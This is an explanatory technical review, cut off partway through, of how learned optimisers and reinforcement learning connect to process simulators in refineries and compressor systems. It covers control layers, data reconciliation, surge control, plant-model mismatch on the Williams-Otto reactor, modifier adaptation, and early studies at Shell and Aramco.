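# Reinforcement learning and learned optimisers on live process simulators in refineries and compressor systems: safety constraints and failure modes

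## How an optimiser is connected to a live simulator and a plant

A process simulator is a computer model of an industrial plant. It calculates the flows, temperatures, pressures and product qualities that should result from the feeds and equipment settings. Engineers at oil refineries, gas plants and compressor stations use simulators for design, training and planning. A live simulator is one that regularly takes in measurements from the running plant, and vendors often sell it as a "digital twin".

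A learned optimiser is a program that chooses operating conditions using a rule or model fitted to data or simulation. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program adjusts its actions by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, is one way to produce such a rule. A simulator lets the program try thousands of operating points without changing anything in the plant. But a simulator never matches the plant exactly, and this difference, called plant-model mismatch, can cause an optimiser that relies on the simulator's predictions to send a wrong instruction to equipment full of hot, flammable material. The harm that instruction does depends largely on where it enters the plant's control system.

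### From the sensor to the production plan

In a refinery unit, such as the column that separates crude oil into its fractions, instruments measure flows, temperatures, pressures and liquid levels, and valves and motor drives change them. A feedback controller connects one measurement to one valve. It compares the measurement with a target, the setpoint, and moves the valve to reduce the difference, or error. Most are PID controllers, named for the proportional, integral and derivative terms they compute from the error. The computers that run these controllers, together with the operators' displays and alarms, make up the distributed control system, or DCS. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, call this the regulatory layer and put its response time at seconds.

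A PID controller regulates one measurement, but a distillation unit has many that affect one another. Model predictive control (MPC) coordinates the control of these measurements. An MPC program uses a dynamic model, which describes how the unit changes over time, to predict the unit's behaviour over a short horizon. It solves for the series of control moves that keeps the predictions near their targets and within explicit limits. It applies only the first move, then takes new measurements and solves again. It normally sends its moves to the PID controllers as setpoints.

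The targets for MPC come from real-time optimisation (RTO), a repeated calculation of the most profitable setpoints. Galan, De Prada and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time reconciled simulation as decision support tool for process operation*, write the problem in the standard form:

minimise J(x, u) over u, subject to h(x, u) = 0 and g(x, u) ≤ 0

Here u is the settings the optimiser may choose, x is the process variables that result, J is the cost, h is the plant model, and g represents the limits on equipment, safety and product quality. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026) gives the usual interval between optimisation runs as hours to days, with extra runs when a price changes or a disturbance occurs. Production planning, the layer above the optimiser, sets feeds and product targets over longer periods.

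The layers deliberately run at different speeds because each is designed on the assumption that the layer below has roughly reached its last target. If new targets arrive before the lower layer has settled, the two layers can keep reacting to each other's changes. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) therefore ties the speed of a coordinating controller to the slowest subsystem beneath it. The same applies to learned optimisers, because the plant still needs time to settle between targets even though a neural network may compute them almost instantly.

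The safety instrumented system is separate from all of these layers. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a limit, an action called a trip. Because the system is independent, a bad setpoint or a failed DCS computer should not be able to disable the shutdown. A trip still depends on the system's sensors and valves working, and it normally stops production, so an optimiser should not rely on trips to stay within limits.

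### How a simulator becomes live

Raw plant measurements contain errors, so they do not satisfy physical balances such as conservation of mass. Suppose a column's feed meter reads 100 tonnes an hour and its two product meters read 60 and 43. The measured products exceed the measured feed by three tonnes an hour. Data reconciliation makes the smallest corrections that close the balances. If all three meters are equally accurate, each reading changes by one tonne an hour, which gives a feed of 101 and products of 59 and 42.

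For a whole unit, the calculation minimises

Σ [(measured value − model value) / σ]²

summed over the instruments, while the mass and energy balances hold exactly. The symbol σ is the expected error of each instrument, so a precise meter moves less than a poor one. Engineers can let the same calculation adjust uncertain parameters of the model, such as the heat transfer in a fouled exchanger. That is the parameter update, and it brings the simulator back towards the present condition of the plant. Updating the model first and optimising on it afterwards is known as the two-step method.

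The hydrogen network of the Petronor refinery at Muskiz in Spain links 18 plants that make or consume hydrogen. As Galan and colleagues describe it, the system collects about 1,000 variables, including 171 flows, 18 purity measurements, temperatures, pressures and valve openings, and averages them over two hours to smooth out transients. A filter discards unreliable readings. The reconciliation then solves for more than 4,400 variables under some 4,700 constraints, which takes a few minutes. Every two hours, an RTO calculation searches the updated model for a cheaper way to run the network. Both the simulator and the optimiser are conventional, and neither learns a policy.

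Updating a model from meter readings can go wrong in many ways. Câmara's *Numerical Aspects of Data Reconciliation in Industrial Applications* found that the choice of settings strongly affects the result of data reconciliation, and that the calculation often stops at a local solution, one that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall. Steady-state models don't represent change over time, so they can be updated properly only with data from a settled plant, and someone has to define what counts as settled.

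*Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (2016) shows how hard that definition of steady state is to apply consistently. It covers commercial real-time optimisation (RTO) packages on crude distillation units at two Brazilian refineries, with a conventional optimiser, a regularly updated steady-state model and an advanced control system that implements the results. One package uses a classical statistical test based on the ratio of the variation between successive readings to the total variation of the signal. The ratio falls when a signal drifts, because successive readings lie close together while the total spread is large. The package also lets the engineer set a minimum value for the variation between readings. Over 23 days of data from eight signals, the test almost never found a steady state without this minimum and found one nearly all the time with it. In one stretch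 of data, the package was late in detecting changes, so the steady-state model received readings taken while the plant was still changing.

In three months that package ran 1,000 times, and the step that reconciles data and updates the model converged in 59.7 per cent of the runs. Many of the model's adjustable parameters for the make-up of the crude oil commonly changed by as much as 20 per cent between successive estimates about an hour and a half apart. The refinery changed its crude only about once a week, so much of that movement must have come from the calculation. The figures are ten years old and describe one installation, so they don't indicate how often today's systems fail. They do show that updating a model frequently doesn't guarantee its accuracy.

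Dynamic models can be updated with transient measurements, so there is no need to wait for the plant to reach a steady state. Dake and colleagues note that steady-state RTO is still cheaper when disturbances change slowly compared with the time the plant takes to settle. Predicting the next few hours for operators requires a dynamic model that starts from the plant's actual condition. Galan and colleagues estimate this condition with moving horizon estimation, which finds the past state and unmeasured disturbances that best explain the measurements in a sliding window. The program then runs the model forward to the present, and from there into the future under any action an operator proposes.

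Dake and colleagues show in simulation that even a well-updated model can fit the data yet identify the wrong operating point as the most profitable.

### Which way the data flow

The phrase "digital twin" covers arrangements with very different risks. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) adopts an older classification that sorts them by which way data flows automatically. In a digital model, people move all data by hand. A digital shadow receives plant data automatically, but any change to the plant still passes through a person. In a digital twin in the strict sense, data flows automatically both ways. The paper cites an earlier review in which fewer than 10 per cent of digital-twin studies demonstrated feedback from the virtual side to the physical one.

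Industry uses "digital twin" more loosely. In *Value maximisation with process digital twins and data analytics*, Mallhi, Shah and colleagues (2025) list three key components of their employer Reliance's process digital twin at the Jamnagar complex in India: a real-time process simulation, a set of data-analytics models and an interactive dashboard. A chain that ends at a dashboard is a digital shadow, unless some other link carries changes back to the plant. The label therefore doesn't show whether a person or software moves the valve. It is more useful to distinguish advisory mode, where the optimiser recommends a change and a person enters it, from closed loop, where the optimiser's output reaches the plant without a person approving each change.

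### Reinforcement learning on a distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling. Steam heats the bottom, vapour rises through a stack of trays, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as the light product, and the rest, the reflux, flows back down the column. Increasing the steam and reflux makes the products purer but uses more energy.

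In the vocabulary of RL, the state is the information on which the program acts at a given moment: tray temperatures, pressure, feed rate, perhaps a laboratory value for purity. An action is what it may change, here the setpoints for steam and reflux. The reward is a number computed after each step, for instance

reward = value of products − cost of steam − penalty × (impurity above the limit)

where the last term is zero as long as the product meets its specification. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, and in recent work it is usually a neural network. Training starts with a poor policy on a simulated column. The program tries actions, records the rewards and shifts the network's parameters towards actions that led to higher totals. It has to count future rewards as well as the present one, because a cut in steam saves money at once and spoils the product only later,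 when the change has worked its way through the trays.

The penalty in this formula is a soft constraint, which lowers the reward for a violation but does not prevent it. A hard constraint is a check on every action before it is sent, whatever the reward.

*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) compares RL with conventional methods that solve an optimisation problem during operation. RL does its heavy computation beforehand and needs hardly any once the policy is running. It can also work with less knowledge of the process, whereas conventional methods need a full model and much more computation during operation. However, the paper describes constraint handling as straightforward in conventional optimisation but immature in RL, especially for limits on state variables.

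On the column, a limit on an action, such as a maximum steam flow, takes one line of code to enforce. A limit on tray temperature or purity concerns what the plant will do after the action, so enforcing it requires a prediction, which is subject to the model's errors. The survey also points out that the scheme assumes a training environment identical to the plant. A policy trained offline is optimal under that assumption, but no simulator meets it. In 2024 the survey still found few RL applications on physical process equipment, and most of them tuned simple controllers or handled small problems such as laboratory tanks.

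### Where the simulator enters the decision

Engineers can train a policy on the simulator, then freeze and install it. At run time the policy maps measurements to actions without using the simulator, which makes it fast. But if exchangers foul and engineers update the simulator to match, the installed policy stays the same until someone retrains it.

Alternatively, the optimiser can run the simulator at every decision, as RTO and MPC do. It starts from the current state, tests candidate actions on the model, sends the best one to the plant and repeats. Updates to the simulator affect the next decision, and limits can be included as explicit constraints. Each decision takes computing time, however, and if the calculation fails to converge, the optimiser has no action to send. The designer has to decide what happens in that case. Holding the last setpoints is an obvious choice but is not always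 safe.

In a third arrangement, the optimiser uses a surrogate model instead of the slow simulator while the plant runs. The surrogate is a fast approximation fitted to the simulator's results or to plant data. Lawrence and colleagues distinguish global surrogates, which cover the whole operating range, from local ones, which are accurate only near the current operating point and need rebuilding as that point moves. A surrogate fitted to simulator results adds a second source of error, because it can differ from the simulator, which can itself differ from the plant.

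A Gaussian process is a statistical surrogate that predicts the result of a proposed operating point and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The estimated uncertainty is usually small near existing data and larger far from them. Himmel and colleagues cite these error bounds as the method's advantage. An optimiser can use them to keep a wider margin from a limit where data are scarce.

However it is connected, an optimiser outputs advice, setpoints or valve positions. Petronor's RTO gives advice. Engineers look for patterns in its solutions, such as a lower flow of hydrogen between two headers, and operators enter those patterns into the MPC as targets. The solutions do not go directly to the MPC as setpoints, partly because they describe an ideal steady state that the network seldom reaches. The MPC, which covers the six most important plants, acts every minute on its own. The site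 therefore runs an advisory optimiser on top of a closed-loop controller, so neither "advisory" nor "automatic" accurately describes the whole system.

Human approval is a weak check if the person cannot tell good advice from bad. Galan and colleagues observe that large processes are sometimes too complex for front-line staff to predict how an operating decision will affect production. Their live dynamic simulation is meant to help by letting an operator try the advice on the model first. However, if the same mismatch between model and plant affects both the advice and the test, bad advice can still pass.

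An optimiser that sends setpoints belongs to the supervisory layer. The controllers below it still move the valves, within their own limits on range and speed. Lawrence and colleagues describe one such scheme for a fermentation vessel, in which an RL program plans the batch and an MPC program follows the plan while rejecting disturbances. Learned programs can also work at the bottom layer. In a laboratory experiment reported in the survey, the policy was a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative term), and RL adjusted its two gains on a pair of water tanks. A learned program that sends valve positions directly has no ordinary controller beneath it to limit the effect of a mistake, so the only remaining protections are the limits built into the program, the operators and the safety instrumented system.

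### Compressors and the limit of reaction time

A centrifugal compressor raises the pressure of a gas with a spinning impeller. Its performance map plots pressure rise against inlet flow, with one curve for each speed. As flow falls from a high value, the pressure rise increases until the curve becomes flat at the surge point. The surge line joins the surge points for all speeds.

To the right of the line, a drop in flow raises the pressure the compressor delivers, which tends to push the flow back up. To the left, the slope reverses, so a drop in flow lowers the pressure and the flow drops further. *Compressor surge control*, by McMillan, Stuart and Hildebrand, describes what happens when a downstream valve slowly closes. The operating point moves slowly up the curve to the surge point, then jumps in about 0.03 seconds from a large forward flow to a reverse flow. It moves along the reverse-flow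 part of the curve as the pressure falls, then jumps back to forward flow, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle takes about two seconds in an industrial machine, according to McMillan's *Compressor Surge Modeling and Control*. The jumps load and shake the rotor and damage bearings, and the loss of efficiency becomes noticeable after a total of ten or more cycles. Axial compressors, which move larger flows, can show damage after only a few cycles.

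To keep a compressor out of surge, engineers draw a control line to the right of the surge line, and a dedicated anti-surge controller opens a recycle valve as the operating point nears the control line. The valve sends gas from the outlet through a cooler and back to the inlet. This raises the flow through the compressor and moves the operating point to the right. McMillan and colleagues calculate the total delay in this loop by adding the valve's response time, the damping in the flow transmitter, and half of each interval at which the instruments and the controller update. The total must stay under two seconds, or under one second if the compressor is to run closer to the surge line.

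Even one second is about thirty times longer than the flow reversal, so the controller cannot respond in time and has to act as the flow approaches the surge line. McMillan describes a backup that uses the flow's current rate of change to predict what the flow will be after the loop's delay. If the flow is 100 units and falling by 20 a second, and the loop needs one second to respond, the backup treats the flow as 80. When the predicted flow comes too close to the surge line, the backup steps the recycle valve open without waiting for ordinary feedback, holds it there until the flow has steadied, and then closes it slowly.

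The same author gives the figure of 0.03 seconds in both publications, and wrote the second as an employee of Emerson, a supplier of control systems, so the two do not confirm each other independently. But even if the reversal took ten times as long, it would end well before an MPC program on a one-minute cycle made its next move. At two seconds per surge cycle, about thirty surges fit into that minute, and an RTO run every two hours or an operator reading a recommendation is even slower. Trips elsewhere in the plant make the problem worse, because the on-off valves that a safety instrumented system closes can abruptly cut a compressor's outlet flow.

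A slower program can still be useful on a compressor. McMillan and colleagues describe a conventional controller that saves energy by gradually lowering the discharge pressure until the most open of the users' valves is, say, 60 per cent open, and that backs off quickly after a disturbance. A learned optimiser could set pressure, speed or the division of load between machines in the same way, leaving the anti-surge controller beneath it unchanged. It would have to treat the control line as a limit, because past that line the recycle valve opens and the compressor uses energy to recirculate gas.

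## The Williams-Otto reactor: optimising on a model that is wrong

Williams and Otto published an imaginary chemical reactor in 1960 so that engineers could compare computer control schemes on the same problem. Its substances are fictitious and the plant is a set of equations, so anyone can calculate the true best operating point and measure how far from it an optimiser with a wrong model lands. This is seldom possible with a working refinery unit.

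### One reaction missing

Konow (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Real-Time Optimization*, a master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), sets out the usual version of the problem. Two feeds, A and B, flow into a stirred tank, where three reactions take place:

A + B → C

B + C → P + E

C + P → G

P and E are products for sale, and G is waste. The flow of A is fixed at 1.83 kg/s. The optimiser sets the flow of B, between 4 and 7 kg/s, and the temperature, between 70 and 100 °C, to maximise the value of the products minus the cost of the feeds. The outlet may contain at most 12 per cent unreacted A and 8 per cent G by weight.

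The model leaves out the intermediate substance C and makes do with two reactions:

A + 2B → P + E

A + B + P → G

This is structural plant-model mismatch, in which the equations have the wrong form, so no choice of numbers turns them into the plant's equations. Parametric mismatch is milder: the form is right and only some numbers are wrong, such as the heat transfer coefficient of a fouled exchanger, and good data can correct them. *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021) also replaces the three reactions with two, but for the whole Williams-Otto plant, including its recycle stream.

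The omitted component, C, makes up only about 2 per cent of the plant's contents at the best operating point. Konow optimised the plant equations and the model equations separately, with the same prices and limits. The plant's optimum is 4.39 kg a second of B at 80.5 °C, where it earns $75.8 a second. The model's optimum is 4.57 kg a second at 100 °C, the top of the allowed range.

At the model's settings, the plant equations give an outlet with about 16 per cent of G, twice the limit, and a profit of about $59 a second. Konow's thesis does not report these two figures, but they follow from its equations. The model must have predicted 8 per cent of G or less at that point, because the optimiser enforced the limit on the model's predictions. Between 80.5 and 100 °C, the rate constant rises about fivefold for the reaction that forms G and about 3.4-fold for the one that forms P, so the extra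 heat mainly increases waste.

### Fitting the parameters, then optimising

Two-step RTO fits the model's parameters to plant data before each optimisation. If the equations have the right form and the measurements are good enough to determine the parameters, one round can be enough.

On the Williams-Otto reactor, however, the fit can adjust only the rate constants of two reactions that do not really occur. Values fitted at 80 °C compensate for the missing reaction at that temperature, but not at 95 °C, where the balance between the three real reactions is different. Refitting at 95 °C produces new values and a new optimum. The cycle can settle where the model matches the measurements well but the plant's profit is still below its maximum.

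A model can match the plant's cost exactly at the current operating point and still have its optimum in the wrong place. Suppose the plant's cost is (u − 3)² and the model's is (u − 2)² + b, where b is the only adjustable parameter. The optimiser starts at the model's minimum, u = 2, where the plant's cost is 1. Fitting the model sets b = 1, which removes the error but leaves the model's minimum at u = 2. Later rounds therefore change nothing, even though the plant's cost is lowest at u = 3.

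The fit corrected the value of the cost, but the position of an optimum depends on the slope. At u = 2 the model's cost curve is flat, while the plant's cost is falling at a rate of 2 per unit of u. According to Marchetti's thesis, *Modifier-adaptation methodology for real-time optimization* (2009), a model must predict the values of the constraints and the gradients of both the cost and the constraints for its optimum to match the plant's. A gradient is the list of slopes, one for each setting the optimiser may change. Ordinary parameter fitting is not designed to match any of these gradients.

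Del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* that two-step RTO can reach the plant's optimum only if the model's optimum coincides with the plant's for at least one set of parameter values. The review *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* calls such conditions hard to achieve and verify. A direct check would require knowing the plant's optimum, which the optimiser is meant to find.

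### A good fit with neural networks

Dake and colleagues tested whether flexible neural networks, which can fit almost any curve, avoid this problem. They used a simulated vinyl acetate plant with a single best operating point. They trained hybrid models, which keep the known mass balances and use neural networks only for the two reaction rates, and black-box models, which use a network for the whole reactor. The training data covered exactly the range over which the optimiser later searched, so no model had to extrapolate. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points for each of six versions, which differed in structure, training data and noise.

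On data held back from training, the average error was about 2 per cent of the mean concentration or less for the hybrid models and about 5 per cent for the black-box ones. The 20 networks of each version agreed closely with one another, which an engineer would normally take as a sign of reliability. Dake and colleagues then let a conventional optimiser choose operating points on these models and calculated what the plant would earn at those points. With the worst hybrid model, the plant would lose just over 30 per cent of the achievable profit, and with the worst black-box model more than 50 per cent. Many models also had several optima, although the plant has only one.

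Only one of the six versions reliably found the right operating point. Its networks had learned from direct measurements of the reaction rates, which real plants do not normally have. Poor data cannot explain the other failures, because rate equations of the correct form lost only 1.3 per cent of the profit when fitted to about 0.25 per cent of the same data with 1 per cent noise added. Another version's networks started from the successful weights and then trained on concentrations, as they would at a real plant. This training moved most of them away from the correct optimum at the learning rate used for the other concentration-trained hybrids.

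The test used learned models under a conventional optimiser, without live updating or a physical plant. It included no safety limit, so the losses are financial. Dow funded the work and employs one of the authors. The result matters for any optimiser that measures uncertainty by the agreement between several networks, because here the networks agreed on the measurements and were still wrong about the optimum.

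### Why the chosen point has a flattering error

Optimisation makes model error worse because it favours settings where the model overestimates profit. The predicted profit at any setting is the true profit plus the model's error, and the optimiser picks the setting with the highest prediction. Suppose ten settings would all earn 100, and the model's errors run from −5 to +5 with an average of zero. The optimiser picks the setting with the +5 error, where the model predicts 105 but the plant earns 100. The model would still appear unbiased in a test on randomly chosen settings.

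The same applies to limits, with worse consequences. If the model overestimates temperature, the optimiser rejects safe settings and loses some profit. If it underestimates temperature, the optimiser can still choose settings that would overheat the plant, and these are often the profitable ones. This kind of error produced the 100 °C optimum on the Williams-Otto model, where the model underestimated G and the optimiser moved to settings that the error allowed.

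The effect is small if the true profits differ between points much more than the errors do. Near an optimum they usually don't, because the profit curve is flat there, so small errors determine which point ranks highest. Thin margins make this worse. In the vinyl acetate plant, profit at the optimum is 7.4 per cent of revenue, so a 2 per cent error in predicted revenue equals about a quarter of the profit.

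Training an RL policy on a simulator involves the same selection, because it strengthens whichever actions earn simulated reward, including those that earn it only because the simulator is wrong. A policy trained perfectly on the two-reaction model would set the Williams-Otto reactor to 100 °C. Policies trained on refinery models, as in the studies at Shell and Aramco, carry the same risk.

### Correcting the slopes as well as the values

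Modifier adaptation accepts that the model is wrong and corrects it only where the plant is operating. It starts from the conditions that hold at an optimum. If no limit is in force, the cost curve is flat there. If a limit is in force, the cost may still be falling, but only in a direction that would break the limit. For one setting u, a cost J(u) and a limit written as g(u) ≤ 0, these conditions are

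J′(u) + μ g′(u) = 0, g(u) ≤ 0, μ ≥ 0, μ g(u) = 0

The prime marks a slope. μ is the amount the cost would fall if the limit were one unit looser, and it is zero when the plant is not at the limit. These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. They involve only the slope of the cost and the value and slope of the constraint at one point. A model that has those three quantities right at that point can be wrong everywhere else and still satisfy the same conditions as the plant.

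At the current setting uₖ, modifier adaptation measures these quantities on the plant and adds the differences to the model. With the subscript p for the plant, the corrected functions are

Jₘ(u) = J(u) + λ(u − uₖ), with λ = Jₚ′(uₖ) − J′(uₖ)

gₘ(u) = g(u) + ε + κ(u − uₖ), with ε = gₚ(uₖ) − g(uₖ) and κ = gₚ′(uₖ) − g′(uₖ)

The value of the cost function needs no correction, because adding a constant does not change where its minimum lies. The optimiser minimises Jₘ subject to gₘ ≤ 0, the plant moves to the resulting operating point, and the measurements begin again.

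Suppose the procedure converges, so that the optimiser returns the plant's current setting, uₖ. Then u − uₖ is zero, and the corrected constraint equals g + ε, the plant's measured value. The slopes of the corrected cost and constraint are J′ + λ and g′ + κ, which equal the plant's slopes. The optimiser's answer satisfies the KKT conditions of the corrected problem, and because the values and slopes in those conditions equal the plant's, it also satisfies the plant's KKT conditions. The same argument holds for several settings, with gradients in place of slopes.

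Take the earlier toy plant with cost (u − 3)² and a model with cost (u − 2)², and add a temperature limit of 410. The model predicts a temperature of 380 + 10u, but the plant runs at 385 + 10u. Start at u = 2:

- The model's cost slope is 2(2 − 2) = 0 and the plant's is 2(2 − 3) = −2, so λ = −2.
- The corrected cost is (u − 2)² − 2(u − 2). Its slope, 2(u − 2) − 2, is zero at u = 3.
- If the constraint stays uncorrected, the model predicts 380 + 30 = 410 at u = 3 and the optimiser accepts the point. The plant reaches 385 + 30 = 415, five degrees over the limit.
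- At u = 2 the model predicts 400 and the plant measures 405, so ε = 5. Both temperature slopes are 10, so κ = 0.
- The corrected constraint is 385 + 10u ≤ 410, or u ≤ 2.5. The corrected cost is still falling at that point, so the optimiser stops at u = 2.5, and the plant reaches exactly 410.

Correcting only the cost finds the unconstrained optimum and overheats the plant. Applying both corrections finds a true constrained optimum. At u = 2.5 the plant's cost slope is −1 and its temperature slope is 10, so −1 + 10μ = 0 gives μ = 0.1, which is positive as the conditions require. A second round does not change the setting.

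### Limits on the way to the optimum

This example needs only one step because the temperature error is the same everywhere. Suppose instead that the plant's temperature curves upwards, following 385 + 10u + 4(u − 2)². At u = 2 the value and slope are the same as before, so the corrections are too, and the optimiser again chooses u = 2.5. The plant now reaches 411. Using this temperature and the measured slope of 14, the optimiser then lowers u to about 2.43, where the temperature is 410.02. The scheme is converging on a point within the limit, but the plant exceeds the limit on the way.

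One batch at 411 may be tolerable if the limit is a product specification, but not if it is a temperature that triggers a shutdown. Engineers reduce the risk by moving only part of the way to each new answer. Konow used 40 per cent, which in the toy example would take the first step from 2 to 2.2 instead of 2.5. Smaller steps make violations less likely but don't rule them out, and they slow the approach. *Real-Time Optimization Tutorial*, a worked notebook, applies a version of modifier adaptation with Gaussian processes to the Williams-Otto reactor. The procedure converges rapidly to the plant's optimum, but some of the points it tries on the way break the constraints, possibly because of measurement noise.

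The model's curvature also has to be right. If the model's cost were −(u − 2)², a hill instead of a valley, the corrections could match the slope at u = 3, but that point would be a maximum of the corrected cost and the optimiser would move away from it. Dake and colleagues found that one of their hybrid models had an optimum in an almost saddle-shaped region, where they expect gradient corrections to fail. So modifier adaptation cannot correct every badly shaped neural network. Faulwasser and Bonvin, in *On the Use of Second-Order Modifiers for Real-Time Optimization*, add curvature corrections, which let the engineer check whether the converged point is a local optimum of the plant.

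### The price of a gradient

Plants can measure temperature and flow directly, but they have to estimate the slope of profit with respect to temperature. The simplest way to estimate a slope is to change one setting slightly, wait for the plant to settle and divide the change in the result by the change in the setting. With two settings, each round needs three settled points, one at the current settings and one after changing each setting. During the tests, the plant is not running at its best known point.

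Noise makes small tests unreliable. In the toy example, moving u by 0.1 raises the temperature by one degree. If each reading can be off by half a degree, the measured rise can be anything from zero to two degrees, and the estimated slope anything from 0 to 20 when the true value is 10. A larger test move makes the estimate less sensitive to noise, but it disturbs production more and averages the slope over a wider stretch of the curve.

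Much of the later research on modifier adaptation has tried to estimate gradients more efficiently. Marchetti estimates them from the operating points the optimiser has already visited, and uses an upper bound on the estimation error to restrict where the next point may lie. Gao, Wenzel and Engell compared four schemes for noisy data on the Williams-Otto reactor and named gradient estimation as one of the main practical difficulties. *Economic MPC with modifier adaptation* estimates the gradients while the plant is still moving, instead of waiting for a steady state each time. The method reached the true steady-state optimum despite estimation errors, both in a simulation of the Williams-Otto reactor and on a hybrid laboratory plant.

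del Rio Chanona and colleagues replace the straight-line corrections with Gaussian processes fitted to the measured differences between plant and model. A trust region, a zone around the current point that the next step may not leave, limits the damage if the correction is wrong. Its size changes with how well the Gaussian processes have predicted the mismatch so far.

### Reinforcement learning on the same reactor

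Konow's thesis tested whether RL could optimise the reactor without the model or the gradients. It used an established algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, which trains two neural networks. The policy network proposes the flow of B and the temperature, and the critic network predicts the reward for that proposal. The policy learns to raise the predicted reward. The program tried settings directly on the simulated three-reaction plant, with measurement noise, and received the resulting composition and reward. The optimiser was therefore learned, but the experiment used neither a live simulator nor a physical plant. It also had no plant-model mismatch, because the program never used the two-reaction model.

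Both limits were soft penalties:

reward = profit − 410 × (excess of A above 0.12) − 2,000 × (excess of G above 0.08)

If the penalty weights are too low, the highest reward lies outside the limits. Konow chose the weights by searching for values that put the peak of the reward at the plant's known optimum. An engineer at a real plant would not know that optimum, so they would have to choose the weights some other way.

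Konow then trained 100 policies at each of four training lengths and counted how many ended at a point within both limits. A second series used penalties that started small and grew during training, so the program could explore more freely at first.

| Training samples | Policies within both limits, fixed penalties | Policies within both limits, growing penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22 of 100 | 19 of 100 |
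| 1,000 | 52 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| 2,000 | 63 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
| 5,000 | 69 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

Ten times as many samples roughly tripled the number of acceptable policies, but most of the gain came by 2,000 samples. Going from 2,000 to 5,000 added only six policies with fixed penalties and four with growing ones. Much of the difficulty arises because the plant's optimum lies at the corner where the limits on A and G meet, and the reward is nearly flat around it, so a small miss in the wrong direction breaks a limit but barely lowers the reward. After 5,000 samples the average miss was about 0.6 per cent in the flow of B and 0.1 per cent in temperature.

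The thesis counts violations but does not report their size, and with misses that small, many may have been slight. A back-off, which is a margin between the operating target and the limit, might have made many of these policies acceptable at some cost in profit. Konow did not test one, and judged the violation rate too high for a real plant.

Modifier adaptation reached the optimum in 13 iterations. The trained policy needed four steps, the first of which covered almost the whole distance. Konow presents this as an advantage in speed, but the four steps don't include training. For each training sample, the plant must settle before a new measurement is taken. If settling took two hours, 5,000 samples would take about 14 months, much of it at poor or forbidden settings. Modifier adaptation would take a little over three days, since each of its 13 iterations needs one measurement plus two extra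 tests for the gradients, or 39 measurements in total.

The comparison also favoured modifier adaptation because it received exact measurements, while the RL program received noisy ones. The gradient tests changed each setting by only 0.0001, which would alter the composition by far less than the noise in the RL runs. With the same noise, modifier adaptation would have needed larger test moves or one of the methods built for noisy data. The experiment therefore shows how much RL needs to learn on this reactor, but not which method works better with real instruments.

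Konow also changed the prices after 1,000 training samples. The average reward dropped, then climbed to a new steady level after about 1,500 further samples. The delay came partly from the program's memory of its last 1,000 samples, which at first still contained rewards calculated at the old prices. A conventional optimiser would need no new plant data, because prices are known inputs to its calculation. Konow concedes this and suggests that an unseen change, such as a drift in reaction rates, would be the more useful case, but did not simulate one.

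The thesis concludes that this form of RL is not ready for a process plant and may be needlessly complicated for steady-state optimisation, where the function to maximise is already known and there is no long-term goal to plan for. It considers RL better suited to dynamic optimisation. *On Reinforcement Learning and Digital Twins for Intelligent Automation* (Cronrath, 2023) reports a similar result in manufacturing. When a digital twin differed from the physical system in a constant, systematic way, general-purpose optimisation algorithms needed fewer trials than learning did. Learning seemed more useful for adjusting parameters inside the twin.

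### Work since the thesis

More recent studies combine training on a model with correction from plant data, which would avoid thousands of trials on real equipment. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy first learns on a mechanistic model. In operation, the policy calculates an input value from the measurements, and a PI controller keeps the plant's input at that value. The policy is then retrained on process data to correct it where the model was wrong. The test case is a different simulated reactor, so the results cannot be compared with Konow's.

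*Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes*, also from 2026, optimises the Williams-Otto reactor without RL. A PI controller adjusts the temperature to hold G at its limit of 8 per cent, which leaves the optimiser only the flow of B to set. Because the controller uses a measurement of G instead of a model's prediction, an error in the reaction equations can reduce profit but should not push G over the limit for long. This method requires an instrument that measures G quickly and reliably, and it works only if the plant's optimum lies at that limit.

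In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, Rebello, Fontana and Schnitman (2026) update the model itself. Pressure swing adsorption separates gases by letting a solid take up one of them at high pressure and release it at low pressure. Their neural surrogate predicts how a unit separating methane from carbon dioxide will perform, and a conventional search algorithm uses those predictions to optimise the unit. When the plant, again a simulation, has drifted far enough from a reference, the surrogate retrains on new plant data. In a run without disturbances, five successive optimisations met every constraint, and the surrogate's predictions stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the plant's results.

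None of these studies repeats Konow's comparison of RL with modifier adaptation. Retraining a surrogate also differs from modifier adaptation, because an ordinary fit moves predictions towards the measured values but does not force the slopes to match.

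## Reinforcement learning trained on refinery models: studies at Shell and Aramco

Konow's program learned by trying settings on equations that modelled the plant. A refinery can't run thousands of trials on its equipment, so engineers at Shell and Saudi Aramco trained policies on process models. Both are early studies, Aramco's from 2023 and Shell's from 2024. Each used a learned optimiser, but neither used a live simulator or sent anything to a plant.

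### Shell: 52 settings on a reactor model

In *Real-time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Stolte and colleagues tried to maximise the output of a valuable hydrocarbon from two stages of catalytic reactors. Their simulator is a steady-state model built in MATLAB from physical balances. It takes 52 settings, such as reactor temperatures, pressures and feed flows, and 12 numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how active the catalyst still is. It returns the production and 228 other outputs, each with an upper and a lower bound. Two further limits cap the total fresh feed and require the unit's inlet pressure to be higher than its outlet pressure.

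The policy's inputs are those outputs and the catalyst activities, all taken from the model. On a plant, engineers would have to estimate catalyst activity because no instrument measures it directly.

The reward is production minus a penalty for breaking limits. In the first version, which used the same algorithm as Konow's thesis, the penalty was proportional to the total violation. Some points that broke limits still received high rewards, so the team afterwards removed any results with violations.

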